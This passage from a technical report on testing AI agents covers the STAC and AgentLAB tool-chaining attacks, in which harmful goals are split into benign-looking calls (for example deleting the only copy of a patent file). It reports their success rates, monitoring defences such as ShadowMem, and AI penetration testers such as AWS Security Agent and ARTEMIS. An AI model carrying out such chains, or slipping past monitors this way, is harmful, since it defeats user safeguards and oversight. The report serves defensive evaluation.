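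A scan of Copilot's web interface would not test this path, because the scanner would log in as an employee and enter test strings in the chat box, whereas the attack arrived by email. The scanner could confirm that the page had a content security policy, and might flag the policy's list of allowed domains as too long, but it would not detect that a service on the list forwards requests.

An API test with two identities would find nothing wrong, because Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to see. A tester who called the assistant through an API would receive the answer as text, and no browser would load the image. She could test the Teams service separately and find that it fetches any address it receives, but she might record that as normal unless she knew that Copilot's page trusted the service.

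## Experiments with tool calls that look harmless one by one

EchoLeak's email got through because Microsoft's filters had gaps. A sequence of tool calls can also do harm when every tool works as designed. Suppose a user asks an agent to compress a patent application into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original because the archive contains everything. Later, the user asks it to free disk space by deleting all ZIP files. Each request is routine, but the third deletes the only remaining copy of the document.

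In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce sequential tool attack chaining, in which every call but the last looks benign. They published it in September 2025 and later added a test with real tools. The attacker is the agent's own user, so the results apply to someone who misuses an agent they are allowed to talk to, or who has taken over another person's conversation, as in the ServiceNow case.

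A test with two identities would not reveal the loss of the patent application, because the user is allowed to delete all of those files. A fuzzer would show only that the delete tool works as designed.

### How STAC builds and judges a chain

STAC produces its attacks automatically, with a different model instance for each step.

1. GPT-4.1 receives a description of a simulated environment, including its data and tools, and one of ten kinds of agent failure, such as ignoring an implicit risk. It proposes chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last call does harm.
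2. A second instance of GPT-4.1 runs each call in the environment and compares the result with the plan. It repairs or replaces calls that fail.
3. Qwen3-32B writes an innocent-sounding user request for every call except the last. These requests, the calls and their results become a chat history.
4. The agent under test receives this history as if it had made the calls itself. Another instance of GPT-4.1 plays the user and tries to get the agent to make the last call. It has up to three messages and can adapt to the agent's replies.
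5. GPT-4.1 also acts as judge and scores the attack's progress from −3 to 3. Only a score of 3, which means the harmful goal was fully achieved, counts as a success.

The agent under test therefore decides only about the end of the chain. Most chains are also short. Li and colleagues told the generator to give at least a third of them four or more calls, but 409 of the final 483 cases have two or three. Four complex environments (banking, travel, an office workspace and a spam filter) supply 390 of the cases, and the other 93 come from 62 simpler ones.

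The table gives the share of the 483 cases in which the attack succeeded.

| Model running the agent | After the first message | After up to three messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 86.3% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 94.0% |
| Mistral Large | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Mistral Small | 80.7% | 91.3% |
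| Magistral Small | 46.2% | 77.8% |

The agents seldom refused. Even Magistral Small, which resisted most often, refused in only about 3% of cases. Li and colleagues say it did better because it could not complete some of the tasks.

These rates do not show that the chain was necessary. For the 390 cases in the four complex environments, Li and colleagues also tried a single request with the same harmful goal and no preparation. It succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full method. In most cases, then, a tester could have found the problem by asking for the harmful action once. The full method also allowed more attempts at the last call, so some of the 22-point difference may come from the extra attempts.

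### Defences that consist of instructions

Li and colleagues tested several defences that only add instructions to the prompt or mark its text. The figures below are attack success rates against GPT-4.1, so lower is better.

| Defence | After the first message | After up to three messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Mark the user's words so that the model treats them critically | 85.3% | 92.5% |
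| List ten kinds of failure to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarise the user's intent over the whole conversation | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |

The two instructions to consider the whole conversation worked best. An instruction to weigh harms and benefits made GPT-4.1 refuse in 29.8% of cases at first, but only 5.8% by the third message, after the attacker had rephrased the request twice.

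The later version of the paper adds a defence called ToolShield, which gives the agent safety guidelines drawn from records of earlier attacks. Li and colleagues found that it resisted persistent attackers better than the defence of weighing harms and benefits, though still not well enough. ToolShield had an advantage over the other defences because its 113 guidelines came from attacks in the same four complex environments used in the tests.

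### AgentLAB's version with newer models

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark of 644 cases covering five kinds of long attack, including tool chaining. It keeps STAC's method of planning a chain and verifying it by running it in the environment, but the attacker writes a prompt for every call and rewrites it when progress stalls. The attacker has up to 20 turns. GPT-5.1 plans the attack and judges the result, and a version of Qwen3-14B with its refusals removed writes the prompts.

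The next table compares tool chaining with intent hijacking, Jiang and colleagues' term for attacks that try to talk the agent into the whole harmful task. The last two columns show tool chaining against two defences: a safety reminder in the system prompt, and Llama Guard, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe.

| Model running the agent | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Chaining with reminder | Chaining with Llama Guard |
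|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 81.5% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 76.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27.2% | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted persuasion much better than the other models but was still vulnerable to tool chaining. Jiang and colleagues conclude that splitting a task into benign calls bypasses the model's safeguards. This is plausible, but intent hijacking had a limit of seven turns, so the extra turns may explain part of the gap.

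Llama Guard almost halved the success rate of tool chaining, but it lowered the success rate of intent hijacking against GPT-5.1 only from 59.8% to 55.4%. The effect on tool chaining is surprising, because a classifier that checks single prompts should have caught few of the requests in a chain if each one looked harmless. Either Llama Guard also received earlier messages, or many of the requests were suspicious on their own.

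AgentLAB's published example supports the second explanation. The user asks the agent to add an appendix to a holiday plan and describes it in innocent terms, but the text he supplies is openly dangerous. A filter that read the contents of this one call could have stopped the attack without any information about the other calls, so the remedy for chains of this kind is a better check on individual calls.

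### What a check on the sequence has to remember

Other chains do defeat a check on single calls. If a filter's only input is a call *a*, its decision J(*a*) is the same whatever happened before. Deleting all ZIP files is harmless if they are old downloads, but destructive if one of them holds the only copy of a patent application. Such a filter has to allow both deletions or block both. Training can't change this, because the call doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases.

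| Sequence | What the last call shows | What the check has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Compress a document, delete the original, delete all archives | A routine clean-up | One archive holds the only copy |
| Find a strategy paper, look up a contact, send an email | An email with an attachment | The paper is confidential and the contact works for another company |
| Read an order, reply to a ticket (the furniture shop) | An email to the customer who opened the ticket | Whose order the agent read |

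The software can sometimes look this up, for example by checking before a bulk deletion whether another copy of each document exists. Li and colleagues suggest comparing the system's state before and after an action, and asking the user to confirm destructive actions. But confirmation would be of little use in their experiment, as at ServiceNow, because the attacker could approve his own request.

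A check can also read the entire history before every call, but this becomes expensive. For a task with 24 steps, it would have to read 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 steps in total. AgentLAB's four authors and Charles Fleming of Cisco have built a cheaper system called ShadowMem. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, describe it as a separate set of security notes that the software updates at each step. If *m*ₜ is the state of the notes at step *t* and *s*ₜ₋₁ is what happened in the step before, then

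*m*ₜ = M(*m*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ₋₁),

where M is a model that writes the notes. A judge then decides about the next call *a*ₜ from the notes alone, as J(*a*ₜ | *m*ₜ).

The strategy paper in the table is one of their examples. The notes recorded after the first call that the paper was confidential, and after the second that the recipient was an outsider and possibly a competitor. The judge allowed both calls but blocked the email. The notes also track what the user seems to want and refer to known attack patterns.

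Wang and colleagues tested several versions on STAC attacks against an agent running on GPT-5.1. The judge and the note-writer were both Qwen3-4B, a small model. "Trained" means they learned from labelled examples.

| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained judge reads the full history | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Trained judge reads the full history | 16.7% | 77.8% |
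| Untrained judge reads untrained notes | 0% | 0% |
| Trained judge reads untrained notes | 12.5% | 88.9% |
| Trained judge reads trained notes | 8.3% | 94.4% |

The untrained version with notes blocked everything, including every attack. Training made the notes useful, and they used about half as many tokens as the full history. When Wang and colleagues removed the known attack patterns from the notes, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time. Removing the user's intent mostly hurt legitimate work. Completed tasks fell from 94.4% to 83.3% because the judge had less evidence that an unusual call was part of a legitimate task.

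The attack rates in the table all fit a set of only 24 attacks, so 8.3% would be two successes and 16.7% would be four. With two successes in 24, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 27% at 95% confidence, so the advantage of notes over the full history is uncertain for attacks. Every version judged calls with some history, so the experiment does not measure how much a single-call filter would miss.

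The training and test attacks also both came from STAC, so it is unclear how ShadowMem would handle other kinds of chains. Li and colleagues object that the system's evaluation replayed fixed chains, whereas a real attacker would adapt. The version of the ShadowMem paper due to appear at a security conference in November 2026 does include attackers who know the design and try to mislead the notes or the judge. In the main tests, these attackers succeeded at most 12.5% of the time, or in three of 24 attacks.

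### One success in many tries

Even with a check on the sequence, an agent may block an attack today and let the same attack through tomorrow. In the furniture shop example, *n* independent tries with success rate *p* all failed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For an attack that works 2% of the time, 100 tries give 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

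The limit of almost 5% after 60 failed tries comes from solving (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, where *p* is the success rate per try. If the rate were higher, 60 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so a tester can rule out higher rates at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a quick approximation of the limit.

| Tries in the test, all failures | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance that an attacker with that rate succeeds within 100 tries |
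|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 87% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

The number of tries should therefore depend on how often a real attacker could try and how much harm one success would do. Sixty tries may be enough for an agent that drafts internal summaries, but too few for one that makes payments at the request of anonymous customers.

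The formula assumes that tries are independent, but in the STAC results they were not. With the instruction to weigh harms and benefits, the first message succeeded in 58.6% of cases. If later messages had had the same chance, 92.9% of cases would have succeeded within three messages, but the actual figure was 86.7%. The second message succeeded in 53% of the remaining cases, and the third in only 32% of those still left. The easier cases tended to succeed first, which left the harder ones for later messages.

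An average success rate also hides how risk varies between chains. A 50% rate could mean that half the chains always work and the other half never do, or that every chain works half the time. With ten tries per chain, an attacker would succeed with half the chains in the first case and 99.9% of them in the second. A tester has to repeat each chain and report its results separately to distinguish the two cases.

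Li and colleagues ran each test once and gave no confidence intervals. For GPT-4.1's 93.4%, sampling error alone would be about two percentage points either way if the 483 cases were independent, but most of them share four environments. The researchers also set the agents' temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable next token almost every time. A deployed agent may run with more randomness, and if the tester is also an AI agent, its behaviour will vary too.

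### From simulated tools to deployed agents

Li and colleagues later added a test that provides the best evidence on whether STAC works outside a simulation. They connected GPT-4.1 to a working file server and web browser through MCP and ran 139 chains. The success rate was 35.5%, compared with 95.1% in the complex simulated environments.

GPT-4.1 refused in only 3.6% of these runs. Li and colleagues attribute the lower attack success rate mainly to what the attacker knew. In the simulations, the program that wrote the chains had access to every file, account and balance, but here it had only the task and the tool descriptions. Many attacks ran into limits on file access or referred to things that did not exist. The simulated rates are therefore probably too high for an outsider, while 35.5% may be too low for an employee who knows which files the agent can reach.

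The model judges are another source of uncertainty. In the test with real tools, a second classifier running on GPT-4.1 mini counted 52.9% of the attacks as complete, 17 percentage points more than the main judge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their main judge comes from the same model family as the generator, and they plan to have people check a sample. Wang and colleagues had people check the labels that GPT-5.4 gave their training examples, and found 98.1% of them correct. However, GPT-5.4 could see which attack each example belonged to, which probably made the labelling easier.

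A tester working on a deployed agent could avoid most of this uncertainty by checking the system itself. The tester would look for any surviving copy of the patent application, including in backups and the recycle bin. The simulated agent destroyed the last copy in its environment, but a company that keeps old versions of its files might lose only an hour's work.

STAC's success rate also depends on its choice of chains. It covers only ten known kinds of failure and keeps only chains that ran successfully, so the rate does not measure how often an attacker starting from nothing would succeed. To test its own agent, a company would need chains based on its tools and the harms it most wants to prevent. It would also need to run them from the first message, since an ordinary user cannot insert a prepared history into the agent's memory of the conversation. AgentLAB's attacker had to get the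 agent to make each call and still succeeded 94.6% of the time against GPT-5.1, which suggests that STAC's high success rates are not mainly due to its prepared histories.

An attacker who can only send emails or edit web pages faces a harder task. AgentLAB tests this kind of attack separately by placing instructions in what the agent reads and leading it through intermediate steps to the harmful calls. This worked in 93.1% of cases against Qwen-3, 21.5% against GPT-5.1 and none against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The tool-chaining rates are not a good estimate of this risk for a company whose agent reads mail from strangers. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these experiments.

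For each harmful chain, the testers should write a harmless conversation that ends in the same call, such as one in which the user really has only old downloads to delete. Otherwise, a check that blocks every bulk deletion would get a perfect score.

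## How AWS Security Agent runs and checks a penetration test

The program that wrote STAC's chains had access to every file and account in its simulated environment. A penetration tester doesn't have that access and must find a chain before trying it. AWS Security Agent is a commercial service that uses AI agents to run penetration tests, and AWS has published much of its design. The service left preview in March 2026, and in June AWS made it part of a larger product, AWS Continuum (AWS, 2026).

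The design shows how an automated tester could find a multi-step attack path. The evidence that it does so is limited, mainly one example of a chain and scores on a benchmark of single known flaws.

### From login to report

The table follows the design that AWS describes in its technical post *Inside AWS Security Agent*.

| Stage | What the system does | What decides the next step |
|---|---|---|
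| Login | Finds the login page, enters the test credentials and keeps the session alive | A model, combined with fixed program logic |
| Baseline scan | Sends test inputs to the application and, if the customer supplies the source code, analyses that too | Mostly the scanners' own rules |
| Fixed tasks | Works through a prepared list of tasks for each type of risk, such as SQL injection or BOLA | The list sets the tasks, and a model decides how to carry them out |
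| Test plan | Looks for unexplored parts of the application and for flaws that might combine, then writes new tasks | A model |
| Specialist workers | Carry out the tasks from the list and the plan | A model, within a time limit |
| Validation | Tries to confirm each reported flaw | Fixed checks and models |
| Scoring | Rates the severity of confirmed flaws for the report | A model |

The baseline scan is ordinary DAST. It records the traffic it generates and lists endpoints that may be vulnerable, so the later stages start with whatever the scanner reached. The customer can fill gaps by supplying API documentation. AWS also recommends giving the system logins for several roles so it can test whether an ordinary user can call an administrator's functions. One-time codes are a common obstacle for scanners, but according to AWS's *Document history*, the system has been able to receive login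 codes by email since August 2026.

The system differs most from a scanner in how it plans its tests. The planning model receives the endpoints found so far, the confirmed flaws and a description of the code. If a worker has confirmed that one customer can read another's order, the model might add a task that uses the email address from the exposed order to attack the password reset. This resembles the search for a path through the ServiceNow weaknesses, except that a model generates the next step to try and nobody has to list the weaknesses beforehand.

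Each worker specialises in one type of risk. It can run code, fuzz web requests and look up known flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. It then reports the affected endpoint and the evidence.

### Searching on a budget

Suppose an application has 50 operations, and an attack needs four of them in the right order. If an operation can appear more than once, there are

50⁴ = 6,250,000

sequences to try. At one per second, this would take 72 days. AWS charges $50 per task-hour, which is an hour of work by one of the tasks the system runs in parallel, so the search would cost about $87,000. An average application takes 24 task-hours and costs $1,200, according to AWS. At the same speed, that would cover 1.4% of the sequences. The calculation also allows only one input per operation. With three inputs for each, there would be 506 million sequences.

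The tester therefore has to choose between breadth and depth. With 2,500 attempts, she could try every pair of operations but would never test a four-step path. Or she could fix the first two steps and try all 2,500 ways to continue, which would fail unless those first steps were right. AWS uses the fixed tasks for breadth and the plan to go deeper where early results look promising. AWS says that finding a more efficient method that works across different flaws and applications is still an open research question.

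A model can shrink the search by suggesting only plausible steps. With five candidates at each of four steps, there are 5⁴ = 625 sequences. But if the right step is among the five only 90% of the time, the chance that the candidates include it at all four steps is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Choosing well is also hard for these systems. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2025 benchmark that tested the stages of a penetration test separately. The average score was 0.41, and decision-making was the weakest stage.

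Feedback reduces the search further. If the tester can see after each step whether it worked, she can find the steps one at a time, with at most 4 × 50 = 200 attempts. The researchers behind EchoLeak had this feedback. In the attack on ServiceNow, the agent's replies went elsewhere, so an outside tester would have had little feedback until the new account worked.

Since August 2026, customers have been able to cap task-hours. AWS (2026) says that a test that reaches the cap stops and keeps its findings. Because the plan comes after the fixed tasks, a low cap probably cuts short the search for attack chains first. A short report from such a run may only mean that the test reached its cap.

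Even without a cap, the system may miss parts of the application. AWS says in its security guidance that the system explores broadly and uses the application normally before attacking it, but may not find every important endpoint. The logs show which endpoints it found and what it did there.

### Telling real findings from false ones

A language model can write a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist. AWS uses three methods to catch such reports.

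A *deterministic check* is a program that applies a fixed rule to the evidence. For SQL injection, the system may try to read the database's version number, which a program could then check. Reading the number proves the flaw without damaging anything. Where no such check is possible, the system *repeats the exploit* independently, following the steps in the worker's report. It also uses *assertions*, statements by security experts about what a real attack has to show. AWS has not published its assertions, but one for BOLA might require the attack to show who owns the record, which identity requested it and the server's full response.

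The methods suit different mistakes. The table is an inference from AWS's descriptions, because AWS gives no error rates for any of them.

| False finding | Deterministic check | Repeating the exploit | Expert assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invented the server's response | Catches it if the check contacts the server itself | Catches it | Catches it if the proof must include the recorded response |
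| A slow server looked like a successful time-delay injection | Catches it if the check compares several delays | Usually catches it | Catches it if the proof must include normal response times |
| A script appeared on a page as harmless text | Catches it if a browser checks whether the script runs | May miss it | Catches it if the proof must show that the script ran |
| The "stolen" record was public | Misses it if the check looks only for the record | Misses it, because the request works again | Catches it if the proof must show that the caller had no right to the record |
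| The application's owner allows the behaviour | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless the customer's documents state the rule |

Repeating an exploit is therefore a good way to catch one-off results and fabricated findings, but it is less likely to reveal a misunderstanding of the application's rules. If the same model writes and checks the report, it may misunderstand the rules both times, much as Yang's two model judges often missed the same harmful actions.

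Validation can also reject real flaws, because an exploit that uses up a voucher or deletes its target will not work a second time unless someone resets the application. By default, AWS reports only findings with high or medium confidence and hides those it could not verify. A customer looking for unusual attack paths should read the hidden findings too, because a step is harder to verify when its effect appears in a mailbox or another system.

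Confirmed findings then get a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends partly on whether the attacker needs privileges and whether a user has to take some action. These conditions can change when a flaw is part of a chain, because an earlier step may provide the privileges that a later one requires.

### AWS's example of a chain

AWS illustrated this with three findings when it announced the service's general availability.

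1. An attacker stores a script in a comment field. When an administrator views the comment, the script steals her session cookie. AWS rates this 6.1, a medium severity.
2. The attacker uses the cookie to open the administrator's pages. This step has no score of its own.
3. One of these pages shows the password for the customer database. AWS rates this 9.8, a critical severity.

The developers had meant the page for troubleshooting and assumed that the login system would keep outsiders away. AWS says its system learned this from the product's requirements document, connected the findings and proved that the whole attack worked. AWS argues that other tools would have left the comment flaw in a backlog and never found the page.

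Isolated checks could miss this type of path because the login system correctly accepted a valid administrator's session. But AWS's comparison favors its own agent, because it assumes that a scanner logs in as an ordinary user, while AWS tells customers to give the agent privileged logins, source code and design documents. A scanner with an administrator's login might have reached the page, and a reviewer could have objected to a password in plain text without knowing about the comment field. The score of 9.8 is also hard to reconcile with a page that only administrators can open, since requiring high privileges lowers a CVSS score. The score seems to include what the earlier steps made possible.

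AWS does not name the application or report testing other tools on it. Its announcement quotes customers who say the service found flaws that other tools or human testers had missed, but gives no details for checking these claims. The example shows what the system is supposed to do, but provides little evidence of how often it succeeds.

### The CVE-Bench scores

AWS also tested the system on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of web applications with 40 known critical flaws. An attempt succeeds if the system exploits the flaw. AWS reports three results.

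| Set-up | Flaws exploited | Success rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task hints, with a grader after every tool call | 37 of 40 | 92.5% | 80–97% |
| No hints and no grader | 32 of 40 | 80% | 65–90% |
| A model trained before the benchmark's first release | 26 of 40 | 65% | 50–78% |

This report calculates the ranges from the number of flaws, assuming the 40 flaws are a random sample. The ranges don't account for differences between runs.

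The grader is a program that reports to the system whether its exploit worked. Some of the flaws are blind, meaning the application's response does not reveal whether an exploit succeeded, so the grader's feedback makes the search much shorter. A real target has no grader, so AWS considers the 80% result closer to real conditions.

A different problem with that figure is that the model recognised some of the flaws from its training data, according to AWS. In one log, it gave the official number of a flaw in a WordPress plug-in before checking whether the site was vulnerable. This knowledge helps a customer who runs the same plug-in, but it doesn't help find new flaws in the customer's own code.

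AWS therefore repeated the test with a model whose training data ended before the benchmark's first release. The rate fell by 15 percentage points, but not all of that drop can be attributed to memorisation, because the older model may also have been worse at planning and writing exploits. It may still have known some of the flaws, since the plug-in flaw dates from 2023 and He and colleagues date the benchmark to 2025. To separate these effects, AWS would have to test both models on flaws that became public after both had been trained.

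Other benchmarks have the same problem. He et al. cite a 2026 study that detected 71 cases of memorisation in hacking challenges and found that success fell by 29% after those cases were removed. They warn that a pass-or-fail result does not distinguish real ability from adaptation to the benchmark.

AWS measured its own product and does not say how many times it ran each set-up. Its general availability announcement cites only the 92.5%. The results predate March 2026, so newer models may do better. More importantly for multi-step attacks, each task centres on one known flaw in a conventional web application. The scores don't measure how often the system finds a chain, how many false findings it reports or how well it tests an AI agent.

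### AWE, a system with narrower specialists

*AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) describes a research system that also uses specialists for different types of flaw. Jaswal and Baghel work at Stux Labs and have no stated connection with AWS. They have published their code, but they too tested their own system.

AWE gives its models less freedom. One model reads the results of the initial exploration and chooses which specialists to run, and each specialist follows a fixed procedure. The cross-site scripting specialist, for example, places harmless markers in the application's inputs and checks where they reappear. It works out which characters and tags the application filters, and only then has a model write an input that fits those limits. Finally, it opens the page in a browser to check whether the script runs.

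Jaswal and Baghel tested AWE on XBOW, a benchmark of 104 web applications, each containing a hidden code that a system must retrieve to solve the challenge. They compared AWE with MAPTA, a more general system in which a coordinating model plans the attack and other agents can run any program they write.

| | AWE | MAPTA |
|---|---|---|
| All 104 challenges | 54 | 80 |
| Cross-site scripting (23) | 20 | 13 |
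| Template injection (13) | 7 | 11 |
| Command injection (11) | 5 | 9 |
| Average time | 53 seconds | 191 seconds |
| Total cost of the models | $7.73 | $21.38 |

AWE's fixed procedure did well on cross-site scripting, even though it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than MAPTA's GPT-5. By Jaswal and Baghel's own figures, MAPTA solved more of the template and command injection challenges, which contradicts their claim that AWE dominates the injection flaws it targets. Across the seven injection types they list, each system solved 46 of 62 challenges, if no challenge counts under two types. AWE fell behind mainly on challenges outside these types.

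AWE and MAPTA differ in both design and model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of each. Jaswal and Baghel also took MAPTA's results from its published evaluation instead of running MAPTA themselves. AWE's cost works out to 14 cents per solved challenge, not the 11 cents in their table, but this is still about half of MAPTA's.

About a quarter of AWE's 50 failures were on attacks that required several dependent steps. Its specialists work largely independently, so one does not build on what another finds. Jaswal and Baghel give the example of a path that AWE cannot follow, which starts with default credentials, then uses an IDOR flaw and ends with a gain in privileges. The path at McHire began in much the same way. AWE has a specialist that compares what different logged-in users can access, but nothing that plans the steps from finding the password to running that test.

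In principle, AWS's planning stage fills this gap. Its fixed tasks resemble AWE's specialists, while the planner has some of MAPTA's freedom. Between them, AWE and MAPTA solved 89 of the 104 challenges in the XBOW benchmark at a combined cost of $29, which suggests that combining the two approaches is worthwhile. Nobody has published a result for AWS's system on this benchmark, so it is unknown whether its combination works as well.

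### Different findings from the same test

AWS says that two runs against the same application may produce different findings. Jaswal and Baghel also ran AWE on a practice application that behaves the same every time, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it exploited a blind SQL injection flaw in 70% of trials. This gives an idea of how much runs can differ. They report ten trials for each type of flaw, although some of their other rates, such as 55%, are inconsistent with ten trials.

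AWS suggests combining the findings of several runs. If each run has a 70% chance of finding a flaw, and the runs are independent, two runs find it 91% of the time and three runs 97%. Three average tests would cost $3,600. Extra runs would help little with a flaw that the system hardly ever finds, and the combined report would also include the false findings from every run.

This variation makes it risky to judge a repair by comparing reports from before and after it. At a 70% detection rate, the next test would miss an unrepaired flaw 30% of the time, and the team could think the repair had worked. Since August 2026, customers have been able to retest a single finding without repeating the whole test, and the system then marks that finding as active or resolved.

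When an attack no longer works, the problem may not be fully resolved, as with the replaced secret at ServiceNow. The team should also test variants of the attack, especially when the fix changed only one value or blocked one form of input.

### Attacks on AI agents that testers must add by hand

AWS tells customers to add attacks specific to AI agents by hand, such as prompt injection across agents, poisoned memory and ways around human approval, and nothing else it has published suggests that this has changed. In June 2026, its reference for setting up a test listed 28 types of risk, none specific to AI agents. The document history to 18 August shows no such test being added. At the start of December, AWS's features page still described the penetration test as covering the OWASP Top 10 and flaws in business logic. A worker might still try a prompt injection, since the list also contains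 "other" and "business logic" and the plan adapts to the application, but customers have no documented reason to count on it.

AWS also offers a limited preview of a newer product with a potentially confusing name, "Continuum for agents", which finds the AI agents a company runs, including unregistered ones. According to Infobae's *Amazon amplía su alianza con OpenAI y anuncia nuevas herramientas de seguridad* (2026), it labels them and keeps an inventory. The inventory helps a company decide what to test, but AWS does not describe the product as attacking the agents it finds.

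AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP03 Implement continuous security validation with automated remediation* recommends a new test whenever a team changes an agent's instructions, tools, permissions or coordination with other agents. A test that covers only web flaws may not test what changed, so each repeat also has to include the scenarios added by hand.

A scenario needs a starting state, an entry point and a forbidden result. For the furniture shop, the starting state could be two test customers, and the entry point a ticket in which one asks for the other's address. The forbidden result would be that address arriving in the first customer's mailbox. The tester may have to check the mailbox herself, because AWS blocks Security Agent from contacting network addresses that the AWS customer hasn't approved.

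Scenarios that involve memory or approval also need their own validation. If a poisoned document leaves a false instruction in an agent's memory, the harm may appear only in a later session. If the memory is then cleared and the validator repeats only that session, the agent will behave normally and the validator will reject a real finding. The validator therefore has to plant the document again first. To test human approval, the scenario has to record who approved the action, because the approval at ServiceNow came from the attacker.

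## ARTEMIS against human testers on a live network

No human took the benchmark tests given to AWS Security Agent, so its scores don't show how it compares with a human penetration tester. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which AI agents and ten professionals attacked the same live university network. ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers built, came second. Most of its findings were single weaknesses such as default passwords, so the ranking is weak evidence that an AI tester can find multi-step attack paths.

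### The network, the testers and the scoring

The target was the computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Each tester received an account with a student's permissions. The professionals received a flat fee of $2,000 and could actively work for up to 10 hours during four days of access. Several had already found critical flaws in software with more than 500,000 users.

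In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and starts sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task. When a session ends, the software summarises the progress, clears the model's context and starts again from the summary. A triage module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other switched between five supervising models and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted.

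Each valid finding earned points for how hard it was to detect (*d*), how hard it was to exploit (*x*) and how severe it was (*w*, from 1 for informational to 8 for critical). The score was

*d* + *x* + *w* if the tester exploited the flaw, and
*d* − 0.2*x* + *w* if she only confirmed it.

A default password rated critical, with *d* = 3 and *x* = 3, therefore earned 14 points if the tester demonstrated the attack and 10.4 if not.

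| Rank | Tester | Valid findings | Rejected | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best human | 13 | 0 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 2 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second human | 8 | 0 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Third human | 13 | 0 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 5 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 3 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
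| 13 | Lowest human | 3 | 0 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS's second place depended partly on the scoring. The third human had more valid findings and a higher severity score, but lost points for confirming most of the flaws without exploiting them. This tester also has 72 severity points in the published list of findings, instead of 64. With 72, ARTEMIS would have been only 1.4 points ahead.

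The formula doesn't penalise false findings, although the customer has to spend time checking them. The researchers rejected two of the 71 findings submitted by the ten professionals and seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. One rejected finding in each group was a duplicate.

The software around the model greatly affected the score. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, an existing agent that stopped after just under two hours. On Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, although ARTEMIS ran on the same models without refusals. MAPTA had solved 80 challenges on the XBOW benchmark, but that result would have been a poor guide to its performance here.

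### What each side missed

Eight of the ten professionals found they could take control of a Windows computer through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen in a browser and accepts mouse and keyboard input. Neither version of ARTEMIS found this. ARTEMIS works through a command line and struggles with graphical interfaces, so it searched online for known TinyPilot flaws, reported two minor misconfigurations and moved on. It also missed two flaws that humans found: an SQL injection that exposed login details and a mail server that let anyone send email in the university's name.

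Working from the command line helped ARTEMIS get into an old Dell server-management system. Modern browsers refused to open the system's page because its encryption was outdated, and the human testers gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that could ignore the problem. Judging by the titles in the published list, only ARTEMIS reported a file server that was already hosting malware.

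Lin and colleagues cite parallel work as another advantage of ARTEMIS. When a scan found something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately started a sub-agent to investigate it, and up to eight sub-agents could run at once. One of the best human testers noted a directory server that might be worth investigating but never returned to it. Other participants found that the server gave out information without a login.

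Not seeing the graphical interface as a human would also explains some of ARTEMIS's false findings. ARTEMIS reported that default passwords worked because the server returned a success status, but the server had rejected the login and returned to the login page, where a human would have seen the login form. Reproducing the finding might not have revealed the mistake.

The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four missed flaws, at five levels of detail. It found each flaw at least once, but succeeded in only eight of the 20 attempts. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising a promising pattern than carrying out the attack. This is plausible, but with one attempt per flaw and level, chance could explain much of the variation.

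### Little evidence of chains

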